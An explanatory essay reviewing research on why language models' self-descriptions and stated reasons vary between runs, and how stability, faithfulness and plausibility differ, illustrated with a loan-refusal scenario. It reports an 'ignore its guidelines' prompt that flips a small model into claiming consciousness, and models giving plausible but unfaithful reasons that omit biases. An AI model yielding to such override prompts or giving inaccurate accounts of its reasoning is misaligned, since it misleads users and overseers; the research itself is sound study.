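# What unstable self-descriptions mean for trust in language models' explanations

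## What a model's self-description is and how it is produced

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to write replies to what a user types. A user can ask a model what it is, how sure it is, or why it gave its last answer, and will nearly always get a fluent reply in the first person. Any statement a model makes about itself is a self-description, whether or not it is true.

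Self-descriptions from one model can contradict each other. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small language model, "Are you conscious?" 25 times. Of the outputs, 23 were denials in stock wording such as "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". When Šekrst also instructed the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 outputs were claims of consciousness ("Yes, I am conscious.").

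People may act on either answer. Šekrst notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording any preferences in its answers. Another company might quote a denial to reassure its customers. The OLMo result may not hold for much larger systems, but it gives both companies something to check before they rely on a model's answers. In more ordinary cases, a student might skip checking an answer because it came with "I am confident", or a clerk might relay a model's stated reason for turning down an application.

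### Three kinds of self-description

A standing self-description is a claim about how the model generally is or behaves, such as "I would not give in to pressure". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that puts its accuracy on mathematics questions at about 70 percent. Anyone can check that claim by running the model on many questions and counting the correct answers. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), questions about "you" tended to draw a statement of policy, while the same questions about an AI in general drew an estimate of how often the behavior occurs. "I would not give in" may therefore be a recited rule rather than a prediction of what the model will do.

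A state report is a claim about the model's present condition, such as "I am uncertain" or a confidence rating of 85 out of 100 for the answer it just gave. Counting is less useful for checking these claims. One can test whether highly rated answers are right more often, but that compares the rating with the answers and only indirectly with any condition inside the network. The question "Are you conscious?" asks for a standing self-description if it is meant generally, and for a state report if it is about what is going on right now.

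A self-explanation is a stated reason for one particular answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model must judge whether two sentences are compatible. One sentence describes a woman asleep at home, and the other describes a woman in front of bookshelves making a shushing sign at a camera. The model should output the label "contradiction", followed by the reason that nobody can make a sign while asleep.

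A model can give its reason before or after its answer. Reasoning generated before the answer is called a chain of thought. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) elicits it with an instruction to think step by step first and an output format that puts the reasoning field before the answer field. In the notation of Pres and colleagues, the model samples a chain of thought c from p(c | q), where q is the question, and then an answer a from p(a | q, c). The reasoning is therefore part of the input to the answer, but the answer does not necessarily depend on it.

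When a model writes a rationale after answering, it first samples an answer a from p(a | q), then a reason r from p(r | q, a). The reason cannot have contributed to the answer, so at best it reports what did. On the page, such a rationale is hard to tell apart from a chain of thought. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* gives average lengths of 31 words for the chain of thought and 26 for the later explanation.

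In many products, a model condenses the long chain of thought, and users see the summary instead of the full text. If the summary leaves out a factor, the user cannot know whether the chain of thought also lacked it or the summary dropped it. When a second model writes the summary, the summary is one model's description of another's text.

### How the text comes about

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The model has no separate routine for questions about itself, so it answers "Why did you say that?" through the same steps as "What is the capital of France?"

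Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a self-explanation is unlikely to reflect real introspection, because it comes from the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process. The mechanism alone does not quite establish this. While generating a rationale, the network also draws on internal values it computed for the question and the answer, and these could in principle carry traces of how the answer arose. Only experiments can show whether the rationale uses those traces.

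Picking the next token usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The network gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ. The probability of picking it is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all candidates j, where T is the temperature. Suppose that when T is 1, the reply to "Are you conscious?" starts with "No" 60 percent of the time and "Yes" 40 percent of the time. About four in ten runs will then start with "Yes". At a temperature of 0.2 the share of "No" rises to about 88 percent, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100 percent. The replies then look perfectly stable, although the network's scores have not changed. The first token also strongly influences the rest of the reply, because each later token has to continue the sentence already begun. A single random draw can therefore decide between two opposite self-descriptions.

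Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, asked five small open models 21 questions about themselves, running each question ten times at each temperature setting. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the average similarity in meaning among a model's answers fell for all five, from 0.82 to 0.70 for Mistral Instruct and from 0.65 to 0.42 for TinyLlama. Contradictions did not become more common in every model, however. For StableLM Zephyr, the share of answer pairs free of contradiction rose from 0.84 to 0.92.

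A self-description also depends on the input, which is usually longer than what the user typed. The company that runs a product normally puts a block of instructions, the system prompt, before the conversation. The system prompt can give the assistant a name, a tone and topics to avoid, and it is part of the input for every self-description that follows. Šekrst tested a similar kind of instruction, though not the system prompt itself. Across ten questions about inner life, telling OLMo beforehand that it had none raised its rate of denial from 58.8 to 92.0 percent. Without the hidden markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, the share of OLMo's outputs that referred to the speaker as an AI fell from 33.8 to 5.2 percent. The share of direct questions it answered by claiming an inner life rose from 8.0 to 32.4 percent.

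Conversation history works the same way. The software feeds the earlier turns back in with each new message, so an "I am confident" from three turns ago is part of the input to the next reply. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Berg and colleagues (2025) first directed models to "focus on focus itself" and then asked about subjective experience. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families often reported having subjective experience after that opening, and almost never did after the control openings. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forum post *claude and performative uncertainty* gives the rate of such reports as 100 percent after the "focus" opening and 0 to 2 percent in the control conditions.

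### Where the wording comes from

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of books, web pages and computer code. It can then continue a text but does not reliably reply as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by first training it further on a much smaller set of example dialogues, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then shifting it toward the kind of answer that raters prefer.

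Šekrst traced OLMo's self-descriptions to the second phase, fine-tuning, by counting phrases in training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which was compiled before chatbot transcripts were widely available. In Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo's own pretraining text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues used for fine-tuning, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. First-person references to being an AI rose correspondingly, from 1.8 percent of the model's outputs before fine-tuning to 31.1 percent after it. Šekrst had expected chatbot text in the pretraining data to be enough to produce the phrase, but it was not, even after four trillion tokens.

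Training on preferences then reduced the rate at which OLMo's outputs affirmed an inner life in reply to a direct question from 25.2 to 12.4 percent. But when the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines, affirmations of consciousness rose from 12 percent after fine-tuning to 76 percent in the released model. Šekrst reads this as a policy tied to certain kinds of prompt and not as a belief, which fits the numbers well. It also fits the training procedure, because raters compare two texts without seeing the network's internal state, so this step can't correct a self-description that is false in a way they cannot see. The evidence comes from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a count of this kind needs published training data, which the makers of the largest commercial models do not provide.

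Training can also push self-descriptions toward accuracy. Standard methods score each output by itself, but Pres and colleagues propose scoring a self-description against the behaviour it describes. For instance, such a score could compare a model's stated chance of success with the share of its repeated answers that are correct. A self-description that came from post-training may therefore be a stock phrase or a fairly good summary of behaviour, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

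This helps explain why the same input can produce different statements. An earlier version of *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* quotes two outputs of Hermes 3, a model with about three billion parameters, from repeated runs of a single prompt: "I am a robot. I have no feelings." and "I am a human being. I have emotions, feelings, thoughts and dreams." Pretraining text is full of people talking about themselves, while post-training adds disclaimers. Prestes suggests that the two compete, which would leave some probability on both kinds of reply, so random sampling could produce either. The study did not test that explanation directly, but the OLMo counts make it credible.

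Sometimes the input only seems the same. The system prompt may have changed, or the product may have added notes from earlier conversations. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's output.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

A self-description is stable to the degree that its meaning stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests this by asking a model each of 52 personal questions, adapted from a set of security questions, in ten independent sessions. The benchmark treats consistent answers as a sign of a coherent self-image, but a model that always replies that it has no preferences would also score well.

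It is hard to measure whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) reduce each answer to its core claim, convert the claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and define instability as 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. Prestes compared a similar measure, applied to whole answers, with the judgments of ten human raters on 80 pairs and found a correlation of only 0.08. A program that detects contradictions did much better, with a correlation of −0.71 (negative because raters tended to give lower consistency ratings when the program found more contradiction). "I have feelings" and "I have no feelings" share most of their words and their topic, so a similarity measure can easily rate them as close even though they contradict each other.

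Deciding whether anything relevant has changed also takes judgment. An instruction to ignore guidelines has no bearing on whether OLMo is conscious, but it changes what the user is asking for. Repeating the same question word for word avoids this difficulty.

A self-description can be stable without being accurate. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 described its own self-reports as unreliable 97 percent of the time, citing an inability to introspect. That self-description is very stable, but if it is accurate, it is also a reason not to rely on the model's self-descriptions, including this one.

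The important property of self-explanations is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The later *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer was correct.

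The distinction matters for what researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, hoped to gain from ordinary language. Their older tools highlight the input words that influenced a prediction, which takes a lot of computation for large models, and attempts to reverse-engineer the network give results that mostly specialists can read. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, the attraction of a model that explains itself in plain sentences is that it could reach people without technical training, such as patients, and help them trust it for good reasons. Plain sentences make an explanation easier to follow, but plain wording does not by itself make the explanation faithful.

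Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. Asking people to rate explanations does not help, because they would need to know how the model reached its decision, and then they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so they ask for measures of whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

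## What follows from inconsistency, and what does not

Suppose a bank gives a language model the same loan application in ten separate conversations with identical wording. The model refuses the loan every time. After each refusal, the bank asks for the sole deciding factor, and the model names the applicant's income six times, the length of her credit history three times and her debts once.

It is tempting to conclude that the model's reasons are not worth much. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

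1. The model's reports about itself conflict.
2. What they describe did not change from run to run.
3. So some of the reports are false.
4. A reader cannot tell which.
5. So no single report deserves much weight.

If one factor decided all ten refusals, at most six of the ten reports are right. All ten could be wrong, because the deciding factor could be one that appears in none of them, such as the applicant's postcode. The limit of six requires no theory of how the network works, because when reports of a single fact exclude one another, the share of correct reports can't be larger than the share of the most common report.

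The applicant gets one letter with one reason. If the letter confidently states "income", it looks the same whether or not the other nine runs would have agreed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper about benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs because a design with a single run cannot measure its own noise.

### Reports that can all be true

Without the word "sole", all ten reports could be true together. A refusal can depend on income, credit history and debts at once, in which case each report would give part of the reason. Income and debts may not be separate factors, since lenders often look at the ratio between them. A model that reports a different part each time is therefore not necessarily wrong.

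A partial reason can still do harm. An applicant who is told only that she was refused because of her income may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of her short credit history.

The word "sole" can also make every report false. Suppose her income is too low and her credit history too short, and either would be enough for a refusal. Fixing only one would not change the decision, so neither is the sole deciding factor, although nine of the ten reports name one that would have been enough. In this case, the reports conflict because the bank asked for one factor when there were two.

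Measures of instability can also count harmless differences. Balani and Panda asked a Gemini model four questions with checkable answers, 30 times each. Every answer was correct, but the core claims, which covered the method as well as the conclusion, varied somewhat. One question asked for a proof that the square root of two is irrational, and there is more than one sound way to prove this.

### Whether the process changed between runs

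Suppose the model writes its answer first and its reason afterwards. The application is the same in all ten runs, so the network computes the same probabilities for "refuse" and "approve" each time. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the computation of a model without a reasoning phase as a deterministic path through the network. Ten different reasons that follow the same answer therefore describe the same computation, and the premise that nothing changed looks safe. The main exception is a silent update to the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) notes that GPT-4 in March may differ substantially from GPT-4 in September.

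The premise is much weaker when a model uses a chain of thought, because each run samples its own reasoning before the answer. The reasoning may focus on income in one run and on credit history in another. Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is therefore not enough to interpret a reasoning model, and researchers need to study the whole range of reasoning a prompt can lead to.

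In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to decide from résumés whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers picked eight prompts on which its answer varied from run to run (46.3 percent yes on average) and generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name. They then restarted each chain from every sentence and measured how the share of yes answers changed after each kind of sentence. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified greatly reduced that share. Sentences mentioning facts unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish as well as English, often reduced it too. A given kind of sentence had a similar effect across runs, so two runs can give different reasons and each can accurately describe what influenced its own answer.

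By the same defence, all ten loan reports could be faithful, but that does not help the bank much. If income really decided six of the refusals, credit history three and debts one, the bank's procedure has no fixed reason for refusing this applicant. Her letter would faithfully report the reason for one refusal, but a rerun might not produce the same reason.

When a model reports on its own state, that state may change even if the task stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models a data-submission task that rejected every attempt, and had them rate their own "aversiveness" from 1 to 7 at each step. One available tool was described as resetting the model's processing state to baseline, but it had no effect on the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used this tool, and fell less after it used a neutral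 tool that checked the system's status. None of the study's 200 runs completed the task.

Szeider suggests that the internal condition may have stayed the same while the rating followed the tool's description, or that the description may have changed the condition, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, and the rating tracked the change. The experiment cannot distinguish between these readings, so it does not show that the ratings were false as reports of an internal condition. But the ratings are a bad guide to how the task is going, which a developer would usually want to know.

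### What ten reports add to one

A reader with only one report cannot tell whether it is true. With ten reports, where "income" appears in six, a second answer in three and a third in one, it seems natural to believe the majority.

Whether pooling reports works depends on how accurate each report is and whether their errors are independent. In a simpler case with only two possible reasons, if each report is right 60 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority among 11 reports is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority among 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each report is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority among 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single report.

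The runs' independence is also doubtful, because they all come from one network with one training history. Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs of one model as 1,000 separate participants. If training taught the model that lenders usually cite income, "income" will win the vote whatever decided the case. For benchmarks, *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds that only adding judges, not test items, removes the error that comes from the judging model. By the same reasoning, more runs average out random variation in the reports but leave any bias that the runs share.

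Pooling also cannot recover a factor that no run mentions. Macar and colleagues note that ethnic and gender biases almost never appear in a model's chain of thought about a candidate. They studied such bias by keeping the résumé fixed and changing the name. The bank could similarly raise the income on the application, leave everything else unchanged and run it again. If the model still rejects the application, income was not the sole deciding factor, however often it appeared in the explanations.

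Inconsistency does not make a single report worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations are more useful for predicting its behaviour than another model's explanations of the same answer. Inconsistency is a reason to give one report limited weight until there is other evidence, and how much weight depends on the model and the kind of question.

### Why reliability limits accuracy only from above

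Test theory, the branch of statistics behind exams and personality questionnaires, makes the link between stability and accuracy precise. It applies most directly to numerical reports, such as confidence ratings. Write a rating as X = T + E, where T is the average rating the model would give a question over endless repetitions and E is the random error in this particular run. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

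ρ = Var(T) / Var(X)

In practice, researchers often estimate it by collecting the ratings twice and correlating the two rounds. Now let Y be the truth the rating should track, for example whether each answer is correct. If the random error has nothing to do with Y, then

Corr(X, Y) = √ρ × Corr(T, Y)

A correlation is never larger than 1, so Corr(X, Y) is at most √ρ. If the reliability is 0.49, the correlation with the truth is at most 0.70. Lin's example is a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, which limits the correlation to about 0.63. The limit is higher than the reliability because random error affects both sides when two rounds of ratings are compared, but only one side when ratings are compared with the truth.

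*Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) gives the same relation in squared form, with the squared correlation between a score and its "true score" equal to the reliability. "True score" is the standard name for T, but it is misleading here because T is the model's average report, which may be wrong.

The rule needs care with real data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for average human ratings across occupations, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30, but warns that this ceiling depends on assumptions about the errors and is not a universal limit. Reliability also depends on which cases are included. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a reliability of 0.52 that even an error-free scorer would have received, because the set of responses largely determined the number. If all the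 questions are about equally hard, a model's confidence ratings should differ little between questions, and their reliability can be low for that reason alone.

Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. By a standard formula, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For ten ratings with a reliability of 0.49 each, this is about 0.91, which raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.95. Averaging does not change the other factor in the equation, Corr(T, Y). If that factor is only 0.2, averaging ten runs raises the correlation with the truth from 0.14 to 0.19.

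The loan reports are names of factors, so correlations do not apply to them directly, but a similar limit holds. Suppose that, in the long run, the model names three factors in 60, 30 and 10 percent of runs. Two fresh runs then name the same factor with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If a single factor decides every time and each report is right with probability a, two independent reports are both right with probability a². Two correct reports must agree, so a² is at most 0.46, and a is at most about 0.68. The simple count gave a tighter limit of 0.6, but the square-root version also works when a study publishes only the rate of agreement.

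High stability does not guarantee a minimum accuracy. A reliability of 1 means there is no random error, but Corr(T, Y) can still be zero or negative. Suppose a model rates every long answer 90 and every short answer 60, identically in each run. If length is unrelated to correctness, the ratings are perfectly reliable but don't help predict which answers are correct. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows a steady maximum reading that has little to do with the water's temperature.

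The bank could also make its ten letters agree by setting the temperature to zero, but it would know no more than before about why the model refused the loan.

### Consistent mistakes in people

People also give reasons that are consistent but wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

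In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the students later had to name a detergent, this pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the frequency of the target word doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent" or "I like the Tide box".

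These mistaken reports largely matched the predictions of people who had only read a description of the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. Such ideas give the right answer only when the real cause is also the obvious one. Repeating the question or asking more people would mostly have turned up the same ideas.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some experiments, the factor that people left out may have been only one of several causes, so the reason they gave could also have been true. The studies also do not show that people can never report such causes accurately, and other psychologists argued that they sometimes can. Nisbett and Wilson's proposed mechanism is useful for understanding language models. A model has read a great deal about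 why banks refuse loans, so it can produce a plausible reason without drawing on anything that happened in this decision.

### Whether the state helped cause the report

A report that comes from general knowledge can be right by luck. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a criterion that excludes such cases. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The answer "income" would meet this criterion only if income played a role in the refusal and that role helped cause the answer.

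In one of Comșa and Shanahan's examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. It claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

The other example passes. Gemini 1.0 Pro was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high one, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH". The reports were not always accurate, but when they were, the causal chain was clear. The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style affected the report.

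A report that meets the criterion should change when the state changes, so variation between runs is a fault only if the state stayed the same. Lin, following Borsboom and colleagues, similarly requires that the attribute a psychological test measures exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. Ten identical reports don't show that either condition holds.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the criterion is too easy to meet. If a man learns from a thermometer that he has a fever and says so, the fever helped cause his report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model's way of getting the information must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

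Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models almost always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, so their reports depended mostly on the style the prompt asked for. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no better than other models did, and no better than chance. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and Song and colleagues leave open whether larger or more capable ones could do better.

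The two definitions matter for different decisions. Someone who only wants to know whether a patient has a fever can use a thermometer, and it doesn't matter who reads it. Privileged access matters when a company relies on a model's report because it expects the report to contain information that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes the same distinction, between reports that depend on internal states and reports that anyone could infer from public evidence. To check whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers need tasks in which they can trace the path from state to report. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) constructs one, but its results leave open whether models without special training have privileged access.

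Instability can be the basis of an accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could generate several answers to a question without showing them to the user, compare them, and say it is uncertain if they differ. This report would meet their criterion because the variation among the answers would cause it. It would probably not meet Song and colleagues' criterion, since a user can ask the question several times and make the same comparison.

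### Explanations from outside the model

Tools that explain a model from outside, the obvious alternative to unstable self-explanations, can also be unstable. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, deletes random words from the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same prediction can highlight different words, especially if the tool tries a small number of deletions. Another tool may define a word's influence differently and rank the words in another order.

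A bank that checks the model's stated reason against LIME is therefore comparing two fallible accounts, and a mismatch does not show which one is wrong. LIME has the advantage that its weights come from the model's actual responses to changed inputs, so trying more deletions reduces the random error in them. Asking the model for more reasons may only produce further plausible sentences.

### When answers or reasons vary

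Someone who repeats a question can look separately at whether the answer varies and whether the reason does.

If the answer and the stated reason both stay the same when the question is repeated, there is no sign of random noise at the settings tested. The reason may be faithful, or it may be consistent but mistaken, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. Some stable self-reports tell a user little about a model's behaviour. Asking again won't show whether the reason is faithful, so the user has to change the input and see whether the answer changes as the reason implies.

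In the loan example, the answer stays the same and the reason varies. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that decide whether two database records refer to the same thing. The models explained the same prediction under three prompting strategies. Even for ChatGPT-5, the most consistent model tested, agreement between the explanations averaged only about 0.6, where 1 is complete agreement. Since the prompts differed, this is a harder test of consistency than ten identical runs.

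The answer in such a case may still be good. Balani and Panda's Gemini model got every checkable question right while its claims varied, so a user with separate evidence that the answers are accurate can keep using them. The bank should not tell the applicant that any one of the model's stated reasons is why she was refused. It can still treat those reasons as arguments for a person to assess, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend. For example, a loan officer can check whether her income is too low under the bank's rules, whatever caused the model's answer.

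A model sometimes gives the same reason for different answers. Suppose it refused a loan in six runs and approved it in four, citing the applicant's income every time. Her income was the same in all ten runs, so it cannot explain why the decisions differed. It may have made her case borderline, so that chance determined the outcome of each run. That would be useful for her to know, but she would not learn it from the letter. The user should treat such a case as undecided and have a person review it.

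If both the reasons and the answers vary, it helps to check whether they vary together. In a hiring task, "overqualified" might appear mostly with rejections and "relevant experience" mostly with invitations. The reasons could then be driving the answers, or the model could be choosing a reason to suit an answer it was already leaning toward. Restarting the reasoning at different points, as Macar and colleagues did, can help separate these possibilities. If the reasons and answers show no connection, we can learn little about the decision from the reasons. Either way, a single run is a poor basis for rejecting a candidate, because the model might invite her to an interview on the next run.

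## Experiments that ask the same question again

The simplest way to measure how much a model's self-descriptions vary is to ask the same question in separate conversations. Some researchers keep the input identical, so that any variation comes from random sampling. Others reorder or reword the questions, or add something that should make no difference, and check whether the self-description changes. All of them must quantify how much the replies differ, and the choice of measure can change the result substantially.

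### Scoring a set of replies

Suppose a model answers "Do you have feelings?" in ten separate conversations. Eight answers are yes and two are no. Each yes contradicts each no, so 8 × 2 = 16 of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs are contradictory. The contradiction rate is 16/45, or about 0.36. The consistency score is 1 minus that rate, or about 0.64.

If one of ten replies to a yes-or-no question contradicts the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs are contradictory and the score is 0.80. An even split gives 25 contradictory pairs and a score of 0.44, the lowest possible for ten such replies, so a score that sounds fairly good can still mean the replies often disagree. The score can fall lower only if the replies include more than two incompatible answers, as when a model calls itself a teacher, then a nurse, then a robot.

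If the replies fall into clear groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and n is the total, the score equals the share of pairs that agree:

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For groups of eight and two, this is (56 + 2) / 90, or 0.64 again. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same formula to a model's repeated translations of software requirements and notes that it matches the agreement term in Fleiss's standard method for comparing human raters.

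Real replies are free text and are not already sorted into groups, so researchers can run each pair through a program that decides whether one statement implies the other (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). "I was trained on text" and "I have no feelings" are a neutral pair. A contradiction-based score counts neutral pairs as consistent, so two replies about different things do not lower it.

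The other common measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is usually their cosine, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two sentences that contradict each other can still score high if they share a topic. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose there were only three, with the first two representing the topic and the third representing yes or no. "I have feelings" might become (3, 3, 1), and "I have no feelings" might become (3, 3, −1). Their cosine is 17/19, or about 0.89.

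Among the ten replies, 29 pairs would then have a similarity of 1 and 16 pairs a similarity of 0.89. The average is 0.96, so instability (1 minus the average) is only 0.04, whereas the contradiction rate for the same replies was 0.36.

Embeddings can also give a low similarity to answers that agree, such as "No, I am only software" and "There is nothing it feels like to be me", which are both denials but share few words. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares claims by the probability that each one implies the other, although embedding distance takes less compute.

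### Small models asked about themselves

*Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* reports both kinds of measure. Its April 2026 version, a preprint, covers 3,150 replies from the five small models described earlier, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 21 questions about identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection, and it answered each question ten times at each of three temperatures (0.2, 0.7 and 1.0). The models had no system prompt or earlier conversation, so the input was identical in every repeat.

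Averaged over the 21 questions, the contradiction-based consistency scores ranged from 0.66 for TinyLlama to 0.92 for StableLM Zephyr, both at a temperature of 1.0. A model would score about 0.66 if it split its answers eight to two on every question. Even a score of 0.92 could include some very unstable answers. A model would get that score if it never contradicted itself on 18 questions but split five to five on the other three, where any single answer would be no more dependable than a coin toss.

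Scores varied by topic. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral Instruct scored 1.00 on introspection and 0.95 on morality, but only 0.56 on consciousness and 0.59 on embodiment. TinyLlama scored 0.43 on embodiment, just under the lowest score that two opposed answers can produce. If the program labelled the pairs correctly, TinyLlama must have given more than two incompatible answers to at least one of those questions. This fits Prestes's observation that TinyLlama and OpenChat often drifted into made-up biographies and roles.

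Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised the consistency score for three of the five models, most clearly for TinyLlama, which went from 0.66 to 0.81. OpenChat hardly changed, and at 0.2 about 29 percent of its reply pairs were still contradictory. As noted earlier, StableLM Zephyr produced more contradictions at the low temperature, even though its replies were more similar to each other. Its replies at higher temperatures may have been about different subjects, so fewer of them could conflict. Prestes found that StableLM often changed persona even when its contradiction score was good, which a user would probably call unstable.

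In Prestes's check against ten human raters, described earlier, contradiction-based scores tracked the ratings well and embedding similarity did not. The raters had to ignore whether the replies were correct or well written. The program's entailment scores had the highest correlation with their average ratings, at 0.80. Simple word overlap had a correlation of 0.07, about as poor as embedding similarity.

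Individual raters agreed only moderately with each other, but the average of ten ratings was reliable (0.93, where 1 is perfect). Prestes deliberately included clearly consistent and clearly inconsistent pairs, which make it easier for a good measure to correlate highly with the ratings. The inference-based scores might therefore do worse on an ordinary sample. Embedding similarity was almost unrelated to the ratings even with these easy cases.

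These models are much smaller than the ones behind most commercial assistants, and the limit of 100 tokens per reply may have cut off some qualifications. The study also has no comparison questions, so it cannot show whether a model is less consistent about itself than about other topics, such as free will.

### Comparison with other questions

Balani and Panda made that comparison in August 2026. They asked a Gemini model 12 questions, each in 30 fresh conversations, at a temperature of 0.7. Four questions were about the model's own subjective experience, four were about philosophical problems such as free will and whether mathematics is discovered or invented, and four had checkable answers. Average instability, measured with embeddings, was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for the philosophical ones and 0.105 for the checkable ones.

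The philosophical questions are the more useful comparison because they have no answer to look up, yet the model gave fairly similar answers to them from run to run. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.007), although each group contained only four questions.

The groups also differed in how the conversations began. Before each question about experience, but not before the other eight questions, Balani and Panda sent the opening from Berg and colleagues that directs a model's attention to its own processing. The software also sampled the model's reply to this opening at a temperature of 0.7 and kept it in the conversation, so the input to the scored question probably differed from run to run. Those differences may account for some of the extra instability. A fairer test would ask about experience without the opening, or put a comparable opening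 before the philosophical questions.

Balani and Panda's measure adds to the doubt because it relies on embedding similarity, which Prestes found to be a weak proxy for human judgment. Their version may work somewhat better because they first reduce each reply to its core claim, which removes differences in style. But an affirmation and a denial can still have similar embeddings, and 30 replies that all affirm an experience but describe it differently could also produce an instability of 0.343.

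Their extraction step labelled each of these replies as affirming, denying, uncertain or conditional. Counting the labels would have shown how often the model changed its position, but the paper reports only the embedding scores. Balani and Panda acknowledge that an entailment-based method would better distinguish a paraphrase from a real change of position.

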